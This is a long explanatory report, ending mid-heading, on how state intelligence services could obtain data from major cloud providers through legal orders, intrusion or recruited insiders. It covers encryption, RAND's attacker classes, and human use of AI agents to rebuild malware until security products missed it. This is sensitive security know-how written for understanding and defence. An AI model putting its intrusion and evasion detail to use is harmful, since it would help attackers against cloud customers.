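# Whether state intelligence services can access data held by large cloud providers, and what this means for AI training and data infrastructure

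## What a cloud provider holds and who can reach it

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network instead of owning them. A cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, runs the machines in large data centres. Its customers, from people with an email account to banks, ministries and AI companies, keep their data and run their programs on those machines. A few firms therefore hold the data of a very large number of organisations, which makes them attractive to state intelligence services, the government bodies that collect secret information by legal, technical or human means. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Should Companies Do Most of Their Computing in the Cloud?* (2015) that most companies get much better security from a cloud provider than they could manage alone, but that an intelligence agency "will prefer the one-stop shop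 a cloud provider affords".

### The path of a file

Suppose an engineering firm in Lyon uploads a design file to Google's cloud with the default settings. Google has described its system in documents last updated in 2024 and 2025. Amazon's and Microsoft's systems differ in detail. Most of the public information about all three comes from the companies themselves, and outside auditors check only part of it. The firm can read its file at every stage until it deletes it. Three other groups are involved with the systems that store the file: the provider's administrators, who run the software; the data-centre staff, who handle the machines; and the makers of the hardware.

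The firm's computer encrypts the file with TLS, the protocol that also protects ordinary web pages, and sends it to one of the gateway servers that Google operates around the world. TLS protection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again under an internal protocol before passing it to the storage service, as Google's *Encryption in transit* explains. Anyone tapping the line out of Lyon gets only ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key. But the gateway briefly holds the readable file, and it may be in a different country from the one where the file is stored. Someone who controls the gateway's software or hardware could read the file at that point, but a technician who only services the building could not.

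Before the storage service accepts any requests from a user, a central identity service checks the user's password and perhaps a physical security key. It then issues a token, a piece of data that the user's computer sends with each later request in place of the password. On every request, Google verifies the user's identity again, issues a short-lived internal ticket that names the user, and checks whether that user has permission for that file.

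Many systems check that a token is genuine by its signature, which the provider creates with a secret number called a signing key. Anyone who holds the key can forge tokens for people who never logged in. The American cybersecurity agency CISA warns in *Securing Core Cloud Identity Infrastructure* that "stateless" tokens, which a service accepts without looking them up in a central record, are especially vulnerable, because one compromised signing key can lead to widespread forgery. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024) examines how a group associated with the Chinese government got into senior American officials' email in 2023 using tokens signed with a Microsoft key. Disk encryption does not stop someone with a forged token, because the storage system decrypts the file for anyone whose token identifies them as the owner.

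Once the Lyon firm has passed the check, Google's storage system cuts the file into chunks of up to several gigabytes and encrypts each chunk with its own data key. It then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with another key, which normally stays inside a central service named Keystore, and stores the wrapped data key beside the chunk. To read the file, the storage system sends the wrapped key to Keystore, which checks that the request comes from an authorised service, returns the unwrapped data key and logs the event. Further keys protect Keystore itself. The top key exists only in the memory of a limited number of dedicated machines and in a backup kept in safes that only a few employees can open.

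A technician who steals a disk therefore gets only fragments of ciphertext, as does a disk maker that hides malicious code in the disk's built-in software. Google, however, can decrypt the data, because "We own and manage the keys used in default encryption at rest", as its *Default encryption at rest* states. Newer services from Amazon Web Services (AWS) also encrypt by default with keys that AWS owns, and customers can neither audit the use of these keys nor delete them. Under the default described in Microsoft's *Data encryption models*, the service likewise has full access to the keys. So default encryption protects data from thieves, disk makers and people who handle the machines, but not from the provider or anyone who can make the provider's systems act on their behalf. A customer can shut out the provider too by encrypting files before upload with a key that only the customer holds,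 but some cloud functions will then be unavailable.

Google also copies the file between data centres, so that a fire or a power failure does not destroy it. Depending on the customer's settings, the copies may stay close together or spread across the world. Google encrypts them as they travel between sites, so someone who taps a cable would have to defeat the encryption to read them. Google does not require encryption for some high-performance traffic that stays within a data centre's guarded perimeter, and a person inside with the right equipment could in principle read that traffic. Google's account of encryption in transit does not cover the very fast links that join AI chips within its supercomputers, so it does not show whether those links are encrypted.

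Data is at rest when it is stored on a disk, in transit when it is moving, and in use when it is in a machine's memory while a program works on it. Data in use ordinarily has to be readable, because a processor cannot do normal computation on encrypted data. The customer has to trust more parties with data in use than with data at rest or in transit. The provider's software runs beneath the customer's program and could read its memory. The processor's maker could also read it if it had built in a hidden function or left a flaw that it knew how to use.

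Amazon has tried to remove its administrators' access to customer data on the machines it rents out. AWS says its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath those machines, gives no one a way to log in to a host or read a customer's memory, and it has published an outside review of such claims by the security firm NCC Group. This does restrict individual employees, but Amazon still designs Nitro and writes its software, so customers have to trust the company's engineering and updates. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory, aims to further reduce the trust required.

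Google restricts its administrators' access to customer data more by procedure than by technical barriers. By default they have no access. To get it, they must be on an approved list, give a reason and get a colleague's agreement, and the system logs what they do. The reasons Google lists are customer support requests, system failures, legal demands, and investigations of fraud or security problems. During an outage, engineers can read data without the customer's approval. Google already has a process and staff for handing over customer data in response to legal demands, and only its legal team can generate the justification that the access tools accept for them.

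Deletion takes longer than most customers probably expect. Backup systems take daily, weekly and monthly snapshots, encrypted with Google's keys, and some of these contain the Lyon file. When the firm deletes the file, Google aims to mark it for deletion within 24 hours and may keep it recoverable for up to 30 days. Clearing it from active systems generally takes about two months, and clearing it from backups can take up to 180 days. For some services, Google also destroys the encryption key, which immediately makes any remaining copies unreadable. Until either the copies or the key are gone, the provider may still be able to recover the file.

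### The control plane

A cloud provider and its customers manage accounts, permissions, machines and software updates through a set of systems called the control plane. These systems determine who may open a stored file, while a separate set, the data plane, handles everyday work such as opening it. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* gives the example of launching a rented machine. The control plane finds a physical computer with spare capacity, connects it to the network, prepares a disk, generates credentials and sets the security rules. The data plane then handles reading from and writing to that disk.

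An intruder who can issue commands through the control plane can read stored data without breaking any encryption. They can give a new account permission to read the Lyon file, or attach a copy of the firm's disk to their own machine, and the storage system will decrypt the contents as designed. These commands are normally logged, so an intruder trying to avoid detection must also deal with the log.

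The control plane can also be in a different country from the data. BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape*, drawing on Amazon's technical guidance, reports that in Amazon's standard commercial cloud the control planes for identity and account management each run in a single region, often northern Virginia. A European customer that stores all its files in Europe can therefore still depend on machines in Virginia to change who may read them.

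### Two states and three storage designs

Geography matters because at least two governments usually have some power over a file. These are the home state, whose law governs the provider as a company, and the host state, where the data centre stands. Google's home state is the United States. Either state can use legal compulsion, an order backed by penalties that makes the provider hand over data or give technical help. The host state can also send police to the building. What either state would obtain depends on who can retrieve the data in readable form. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (Schwartz, 2018) showed that this varies with how the storage is designed, and distinguished three designs.

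In a "Data Shard" cloud, the provider splits a file into pieces, stores them in several countries and keeps moving them. Google's cloud worked this way when Schwartz wrote, and only a team in the United States could reassemble the pieces. A country that seized disks on its territory would have had only fragments, while the United States could request all the data from one office. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania ruled that a warrant obliged Google to produce such data, reasoning that the search would take place in the United States, where the FBI would read the files. The judge also worried about having to ask a foreign government for the data instead, since with moving data "no one knows which country to ask".

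"Data Localization" keeps the data in one country or region. In the best-known dispute over it, an American appeals court held in 2016 that a United States warrant did not reach email that Microsoft stored in Dublin, because the messages were in Ireland. Microsoft's staff could retrieve them from Redmond, Washington, as easily as from Dublin, so the obstacle was purely legal, and Congress removed it by statute in 2018. Schwartz contrasts this partial localisation with complete localisation, in which nobody outside the region can reach the data, and counted the European clouds of Amazon and Microsoft as complete. Schwartz relied on the companies' own web pages for that judgement, and the location of Amazon's permission systems is a reason to treat it with some caution.

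A "Data Trust" separates the company that builds the cloud from the one that can open the files. Microsoft Cloud Germany stored data in Frankfurt and Magdeburg, and an independent German company, T-Systems, held the only keys. Microsoft could enter only for specified tasks such as maintenance, for a limited time and under T-Systems' supervision. If served with an American order, Microsoft would have had no readable data to hand over. The design moved that ability to Germany, where T-Systems could have handed over everything under a German order. Microsoft also still wrote the software that T-Systems ran, and a contract cannot rule out a tampered-with update.

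### What counts as access

A state has access to data when it obtains the data in readable form or can change it. A state that has only copied ciphertext does not yet have access, though it may keep the copy in the hope of getting the key later. Metadata such as timestamps, network addresses and file sizes shows who stores how much and when, and Google promises only a degree of protection for it that is "reasonable for ongoing performance and operations".

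A state can obtain the data of chosen accounts (targeted access) or collect whatever passes a certain point or lies in a certain store (bulk access). A stolen password gives targeted access. A signing key or command over the control plane can allow bulk access, so providers guard them more closely.

How long the access lasts also matters. A state that wants a blueprint may need only one copy of a file, but a state that wants to follow a negotiation needs access every day. A stolen token works until it expires, and a stolen signing key works until the provider stops accepting it, which may take years if nobody notices the theft.

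State access to cloud data can be secret from the customer alone, since a provider knows about a legal order but the customer may not, or from both, as in a successful break-in. Some states care a great deal about discovery because it ends their access and causes a diplomatic dispute, while others accept it once they have the data they wanted.

Encryption keeps data unreadable to a spy, while integrity checks let the receiver detect changes made in transit. A spy who only reads the data leaves the customer's work intact, but one who can write to where the data is stored could change a figure in the Lyon firm's design, and the firm might build from the altered design.

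Whether a state could get in depends on these points. For example, if an American agency wants the Lyon firm's file once and does not mind Google knowing, its only difficulty is getting a valid order. Once it has one, it does not need hackers, because Google's legal team approves the request and an employee retrieves the file. Encryption does not prevent this because Google has the keys.

For a state with no legal hold over Google, secretly reading everything Google's French customers store over several years would be among the hardest operations an intelligence service could attempt. The service would have to capture something that opens many accounts at once, keep it working while Google changes its keys and replaces its software, and move enormous amounts of data past Google's systems for spotting unusual access. If the state wanted only the Lyon file and did not mind being discovered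 a week later, the stolen login of one careless engineer at the firm might be enough.

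## How capable a state attacker is and how difficulty is judged

An estimate of how hard it is to break into a cloud means little unless it specifies the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, provides a scale for classifying attackers. RAND developed the scale to work out how to prevent the theft of trained AI models, but most of it applies to any well-guarded data.

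### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on their staffing, duration, budget, and what the attackers already have in place.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the operation starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
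| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for the insider, access to sensitive systems |
| OC4: standard operations of leading states | 100 people, including specialists in recruiting sources and in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
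| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state resources, with infrastructure and access built over decades |

These figures are boundaries that RAND drew after consulting experts. They do not come from the accounts of real operations.

A class describes an operation, so a single intelligence service can work at both OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Going from OC4 to OC5 multiplies the staff by ten and the budget by a hundred. It also adds resources that money cannot buy quickly, such as access to a telephone company's systems that the state gained years earlier for another purpose.

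The estimate of 100 a year fits the little evidence there is. Leaked documents reported by the *Washington Post* in 2013 showed that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. RAND also cites testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. But the director was addressing the congressional subcommittee that handles the FBI's budget, and so had a reason to stress the threat.

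Most organisations therefore need to ask whether a state would use one of its standard operations against them. The engineering firm in Lyon might justify one if its designs had a military use. A large cloud provider holds the data of many such firms and could justify an OC5 operation.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, which are separate techniques for getting closer to the data. It included a vector if there was evidence that it had been used, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that states had used it in secret. The 32 people it interviewed included government security specialists, industry security professionals and AI company staff.

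With their help, RAND scored how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. The scores within each group range as follows.

| Group (number of vectors) | Examples | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Using software flaws, patched or unknown | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 |
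| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff, guessing passwords | 3–5 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Planted backdoors, stolen secret keys | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Bypassing the security system (3) | Wrong settings, forgotten copies of data | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Wiretaps, reading a machine's stray emissions | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
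| Physical access (7) | Planted devices, armed break-in | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with a supplier's product | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate | 1–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

For ordinary hacking, an OC5 operation has little advantage over an OC4 one. Both score 5 for tricking staff, using exposed credentials, and finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. OC5's lead is largest, at two points, for six other vectors: reaching computers with no outside connection, slipping past a building's entry controls, breaking in with weapons, planting a job candidate, pressuring an organisation, and obtaining access that the organisation itself approves. So according to RAND's experts, the extra money and people mainly help a state reach buildings, isolated machines and staff.

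Nine attack vectors score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 but higher for at least one class of state attacker (RAND's text counts eight such vectors). They include planted backdoors and job candidates. A company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against them.

The 2023 attack that used a stolen signing key to access American officials' email falls under the vector that RAND calls "access to secret material undermining a protocol". RAND scores this vector only 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, so attacks with low scores can still happen.

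When RAND set these scores, it assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic security, so a score of 5 does not mean that a state has an 80 per cent chance of success against Google. Each score also covers a single step, and most operations need several. An operation with three steps and a 70 per cent chance at each succeeds about 34 per cent of the time. But a state can try again, and an attack with a 20 per cent chance of success will work at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 per cent of the time.

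RAND's experts agreed much less about states than about criminals, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that matter here. They disagreed most about attacks through a machine's stray emissions and about whether attackers have large stocks of zero-days. Most of them scored fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND describes its figures as a "center of mass" of opinion. The list also assumes a foreign state acting in secret, so it leaves out legal orders, which may be the easiest route for a provider's home state.

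RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to the know-how behind AI models. It extended the list to 44 attack vectors with the help of 20 experts, who worried most about human intelligence. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and wrong settings, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

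### Mickens and Joyce on defence

James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, thought there was no point in trying to resist a state attacker. In a comic essay, *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014) wrote that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", referring to Israel's foreign intelligence service. He recommended strong passwords against a vengeful former partner, strong passwords and common sense against criminals, and "magical amulets" against Mossad. His serious complaint was that security researchers spent their time on exotic attacks while ordinary people still had no good way to manage their passwords. On this view, an organisation should do the basics well and spend nothing on keeping out a state.

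Two years later, Rob Joyce gave defenders more reason to try. He ran Tailored Access Operations, the part of the American National Security Agency (NSA) that breaks into foreign networks. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), he told a conference in San Francisco how to frustrate such units. *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (Ferran, 2016) reports that he described six steps in an attack: studying the target, getting in, securing a lasting foothold, installing tools, moving to the machine that holds the data, and copying the data out. Joyce said the NSA succeeded by knowing a network better than the people who set it up.

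Joyce also played down zero-days. In a large network, "persistence and focus will get you in" without them, because other ways are easier, less risky and often more productive. According to Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System*, the NSA looks above all for the credentials of network administrators. It also watches for brief lapses, such as a weekend when a company opens its network so a supplier can repair a machine remotely. Other ways in include heating systems and personal devices on which employees' children have installed games.

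Joyce said that "well-run networks really do make our job hard" and recommended basic measures: giving access only to people who need it, dividing the network into separate parts, installing patches, removing passwords written into software, and having someone read the logs.

Joyce had reasons to leave things out, since the unit's operations were secret and a talk about passwords gives away little. Packet Storm points out that he did not mention Quantum insert, a technique for injecting code into web traffic that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ used to hack the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom. RAND's experts also gave a standard state operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance of having direct access to zero-days at scale. These accounts are compatible because a service with rare tools still has good reason to try a stolen password first, as it loses less if someone notices.

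Mickens considered only whether a determined state gets in. Joyce's measures also affect how long it takes and how likely the defender is to notice. Those effects may persuade a service that runs a hundred operations a year and can choose its targets to wait or go elsewhere. The measures would probably only delay an OC5 operation against a target the state considers essential. RAND's experts split in a similar way. Some claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought that protection designed for criminals and insiders would be enough against anyone. RAND itself judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

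### Six meanings of "hard"

An operation can be hard because it costs a lot, takes a long time, needs rare skills, will probably fail, will probably be discovered, or would do great damage if discovered. An operation can be hard in some of these ways and easy in others. For example, bribing an administrator may cost little and need no technical skill, but the intelligence officer responsible may be caught and imprisoned.

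The cost of an attack depends heavily on what the state already has. Suppose a way of breaking into Chrome costs $500,000 to buy or develop, a figure RAND uses as an illustration. A criminal who uses it once spends $500,000 on one victim, while a state that uses it in 50 operations spends $10,000 on each, although each use raises the risk that someone will discover the flaw and fix it. For that reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) separates an attacker's infrastructure, which it already controls, from its money, which determines what more it can acquire. It also notes that little evidence exists about what high-end operations cost, because they are rare and outsiders can seldom reconstruct how states paid for them.

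Detection matters less if it comes a year later, when the stolen information is out of date. A state that is caught may lose its access, some diplomatic goodwill and a tool that other operations depend on, and the police may arrest the people involved.

Suppose an American agency suspects that the Lyon firm is designing parts for a sanctioned missile programme, and wants the design file from Google's cloud. The agency could use the law, break in, or recruit someone.

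A legal order would take some lawyers' time and might take days or weeks. If American law allowed an order for this purpose, the agency would almost certainly get the file. Only Google would need to know. If the order became public, the French government might protest and some European customers might leave American clouds, but the agency would not lose a secret tool and none of its officers would risk arrest.

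The agency would probably attack the firm rather than Google's own systems. It could use servers and software it already had to trick an engineer into giving up a login. RAND's scores suggest that this kind of trick has a more than 80 per cent chance of working against an average company, though RAND was scoring steps towards stealing an AI model. The work might take weeks. Google or the firm might notice a login from an unusual place, and the agency could then lose its access and the servers it was using against other targets. France is an ally of the United States, so discovery would also be embarrassing.

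Recruiting one of Google's engineers might take an intelligence officer months. RAND gives a standard state operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding through bribes and cooperation. The engineer already has permission to open the file, so the company's systems would detect nothing unusual. The engineer could also explain the design and perhaps name the customer, information that a stolen file might not contain. But the officer has to reveal some of the plan to someone who can refuse and call the police, and both of them could go to prison.

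If the agency wanted only the file and had grounds for a legal order, it would probably seek one. It might break in if it feared a leak from Google or could not get an order, and it might recruit an insider if it wanted to know what the firm planned to do next. A state with no legal power over Google would have to break in or recruit an insider. If its relations with France were already bad, it would also have less to lose from being caught.

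### What the public record leaves out

Almost everything the public knows about state intrusions comes from those that were discovered. A count of known breaches leaves out successful operations that stayed secret, so it understates what states can do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, though outsiders cannot check this.

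RAND also states that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. It cites Ablon and Bogart's 2017 research on how long software flaws remain secret, which is not evidence of how long intruders remain in a network.

Failures are hard to count too. Intelligence services do not announce that they have given up on a target, and a provider that blocks an attack may not know who was behind it or may want to keep its own methods private. This makes states look more successful than they are. Secret successes have the opposite effect, and nobody outside the intelligence services is well placed to know which effect is larger.

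Even the published cases are hard to compare. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that knowledge of past operations is scattered across incident reports, academic case studies and the products of security firms, with no consistent way of describing the operations. It proposes a common database that would record each operation's tools, target, defences and outcome.

Identifying who carried out an attack is also difficult. After Joyce's talk, a researcher from the security firm Kaspersky asked about attackers who alter the evidence to frame someone else. Joyce replied that attribution is very hard, but that the audience should believe the American government when it names a culprit, even though it cannot publish all its evidence. That may be good advice, but it means trusting a government that has its own interests in the matter.

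### AI agents and the cost of intrusion

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work that an intrusion used to require of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian or European government bodies, and copied email from the cloud accounts of at least eight organisations.

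Security products recognise malicious software that they have seen before. Attackers used to have to rewrite detected software by hand, which took time and money. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its software against security products, then change and rebuild it until none detected it. Agents also registered web addresses, sent deceptive emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Humans chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions.

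Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it says attackers can outpace them "at least in theory". Its evidence shows what the attackers did more clearly than how much AI helped them, since nobody can observe the same group working without AI. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and sees only activity on its own service. On the other hand, these attackers did not use its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

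AI also makes RAND's lower classes harder to tell apart, because the classes depend on how many people an attacker has, and a few people with AI agents can now do work that once needed many. In another case, criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Anthropic says investigators can no longer infer who is behind an operation from its sophistication. But AI doesn't give criminals legal cover or access to tapped cables. It has probably done more to bring OC3 closer to OC4 in ordinary hacking than to bring anyone closer to OC5, whose main advantages are physical access and human sources.

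If an attacker uses a company's AI model, the company may notice, as Anthropic did. Attackers can avoid this risk by running AI inside clouds they have broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found hackers linked to China doing this. They use the victim's computing power and face less outside monitoring. AI companies' reports about misuse of their own services would miss much of this activity.

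US Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, according to Finley (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

An unnamed official gave a more limited account. The official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official's account is safer to rely on than Warner's because it is more specific, though anonymous, while Warner's is second-hand. Even the more limited account matters for judging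 how hard intrusion is, because finding flaws in well-guarded systems used to take scarce experts a long time. How much easier an outsider's task would become depends on what access the testers had at the start.

In a letter quoted by the Associated Press, more than 100 security experts and executives called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But many said they regularly used other models for security audits, including open-source ones, which a foreign intelligence service could run on its own machines.

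## Legal orders to providers under United States law

The United States can order Amazon, Microsoft and Google to hand over data because they are based there. Its agencies mainly use three kinds of order.

| Order | Who approves it | Whose data | What it yields | Secrecy | How a provider can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant under the Stored Communications Act | A judge, who must find probable cause that the account holds evidence of a crime | Anyone's | Stored content and customer records | The provider may tell the customer unless a judge forbids it | Ask the court to cancel or narrow it |
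| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Anyone's, if relevant to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation | Certain records, but no content | The FBI can impose a gag | Ask a court to review the letter or the gag |
| Section 702 directive | Two senior officials, under rules that a secret court approves each year | Foreigners outside the United States who probably have foreign intelligence | Content and records, past and future | Classified | Petition the secret court |

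### Warrants and the Microsoft Ireland case

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer messaging, storage or computer processing to the public. To get a warrant, investigators must swear to facts showing that a specific account probably holds evidence of a specific crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) stresses that warrants do not allow bulk collection. A judge can forbid the provider to tell the customer about the warrant if there is reason to think that doing so would, for example, endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. Department policy generally limits these gag orders to a year.

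A warrant requires a suspected crime, which limits its use for spying. An agency cannot get one just to learn a foreign ministry's negotiating position. But the FBI is both a police force and an intelligence service, and many of the activities it watches for, such as espionage and sanctions evasion, are crimes. If the Lyon engineering firm were supplying a sanctioned missile programme in breach of American law, a judge might well grant a warrant for its files.

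Until 2018 it was unclear whether a warrant covered data stored abroad. In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York approved a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drugs case. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were stored in Dublin. The government argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, so Microsoft had to produce any data it controlled, wherever that data was stored. Microsoft replied that the search would take place in Ireland and that Congress had never extended the statute to searches abroad.

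Schwartz notes that after Microsoft won its appeal, judges in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, California and Washington, D.C., ordered Google to produce data stored abroad. Meanwhile, according to the Department of Justice, some providers refused to produce such data even when both the crime and the suspects were American.

Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. It created no new kind of warrant, and investigators still have to show probable cause. The duty to disclose depends on who can retrieve the data, regardless of who owns it. The U.S. Department of Justice cites an international definition under which a company controls data that it can freely produce, even if the data is stored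 elsewhere.

The rule also covers foreign providers that do enough business in the United States for its courts to have jurisdiction over them. If a customer moves from Amazon to a European provider with American operations, US authorities may therefore still be able to order the new provider to hand over the customer's data.

### A German company's files in Frankfurt

Suppose a Munich toolmaker stores its files in Frankfurt with the German subsidiary of an American cloud provider, and a prosecutor serves a warrant on the parent company in Seattle. The court has jurisdiction over the parent, so the dispute would be about whether the parent controls the files. The Department of Justice calls this "a fact-dependent inquiry".

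If an American parent company's engineers in Seattle can open a German subsidiary's files with their normal permissions, the parent almost certainly has control of those files. The case is harder if only the subsidiary's staff in Germany can open them. In civil lawsuits, some American courts ask whether a parent has a legal right to a subsidiary's documents, and others ask whether it can get them in practice. A parent that can replace the subsidiary's managers would struggle to deny control under the practical test, though it could argue that German law forbids those managers to hand over the files. European "sovereign clouds" are attempts to remove the parent's control altogether.

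If the toolmaker holds the only encryption keys, the parent can produce only ciphertext. The CLOUD Act gives the government no new power to make a provider decrypt data.

The provider might also have to break European law to obey the warrant. The CLOUD Act gives it a specific right to object on this ground only if the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia had agreements in force by 2024, but Germany did not. Without such an agreement, the provider would have to rely on an older doctrine under which the judge weighs both countries' interests and could still order it to hand over the files.

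American prosecutors often have reasons not to compel a cloud provider to produce a customer's data. Guidance from 2017 advises them to ask the business itself for its data where practical. According to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, since 2023 they have also needed approval from the Justice Department's international office before compelling a provider to produce evidence they know is abroad. These policies help a toolmaker whose employee is under investigation more than one that is itself a suspect, because asking a suspect for its files would reveal the investigation.

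### National security letters

The FBI can issue a national security letter without going to a judge. In the letter, it can demand that a cloud provider hand over a subscriber's identity and records such as who emailed whom and when. The FBI could use a letter to find out who at the Lyon firm uses an account, but not to get the design file.

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, shows that the FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025. These totals include letters to banks and credit agencies, so they do not show how many went to cloud providers.

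The FBI can forbid the recipient to reveal the letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure could cause harm, for example to national security. Since 2015, a recipient has been able to make the government justify the gag in court. The customer usually cannot object because they do not know about the letter.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008, is much better suited to intelligence work because it does not require suspicion of a crime. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose eleven federal judges work mostly in secret. In the certifications, they specify the kinds of intelligence the agencies want and set rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data collected. The court approves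 the rules for up to a year.

The NSA and the FBI then choose the targets without a judge approving each one. For each email address or other identifier, they must record why they believe its user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have relevant intelligence. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's decisions afterwards. The government sends the provider a directive requiring it to help collect the target's communications.

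ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, about a fifth more than the 291,824 in 2024. The agencies had only 606 targets in 2025 under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause for each target. A target can be an organisation as well as a person, and collection also takes in messages from everyone who writes to the target. ODNI says that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, and the agencies do have to select each identifier, but a programme with 350,000 targets can still collect an enormous amount of data.

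The court has approved certifications covering foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The Lyon firm's supposed missile work might fall under the weapons category. If so, an agency could collect the firm's email without evidence of a crime, and no judge would consider the firm individually.

The firm would probably never find out. The government must notify criminal defendants if it plans to use evidence from this surveillance against them, but ODNI reports that none of the notices given from 2023 to 2025 involved Section 702.

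### PRISM and "direct access"

In June 2013, the public learned how the government used Section 702 to obtain data from internet companies, when the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The slides described a programme called PRISM and named Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, YouTube, Skype, AOL and Apple as participants. They did not name Amazon. The material available through PRISM included email, chats, photos, stored data and file transfers.

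One slide described "collection directly from the servers" of these companies. The companies denied giving the government direct access and said they responded only to legal demands. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, largely supported their account. It found that the government sends identifiers such as email addresses to a provider, which must hand over the matching communications, so the NSA could not search Google's servers freely.

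The dispute was partly about what "direct" means. The NSA considered data from a company direct compared with data from a tapped cable. The *Post* also reported that the FBI kept equipment on company premises to retrieve the data and pass it to the NSA. This arrangement would be faster and more automatic than the companies' denials suggested, but it would not give the NSA free access to every account.

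At least in 2011, PRISM was also the main source of internet data under Section 702. The surveillance court recorded in an opinion that year that the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under the law, about 91 per cent of them from providers.

In 2007 Yahoo refused directives issued under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702, arguing that they violated the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The surveillance court ordered it to comply in 2008, and the government threatened a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo complied but continued its appeal, which it lost that August. The public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013, and most of the documents stayed secret until 2014. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, another company refused Section 702 directives in 2014 and also lost.

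### The data-centre ruling and the wider definition

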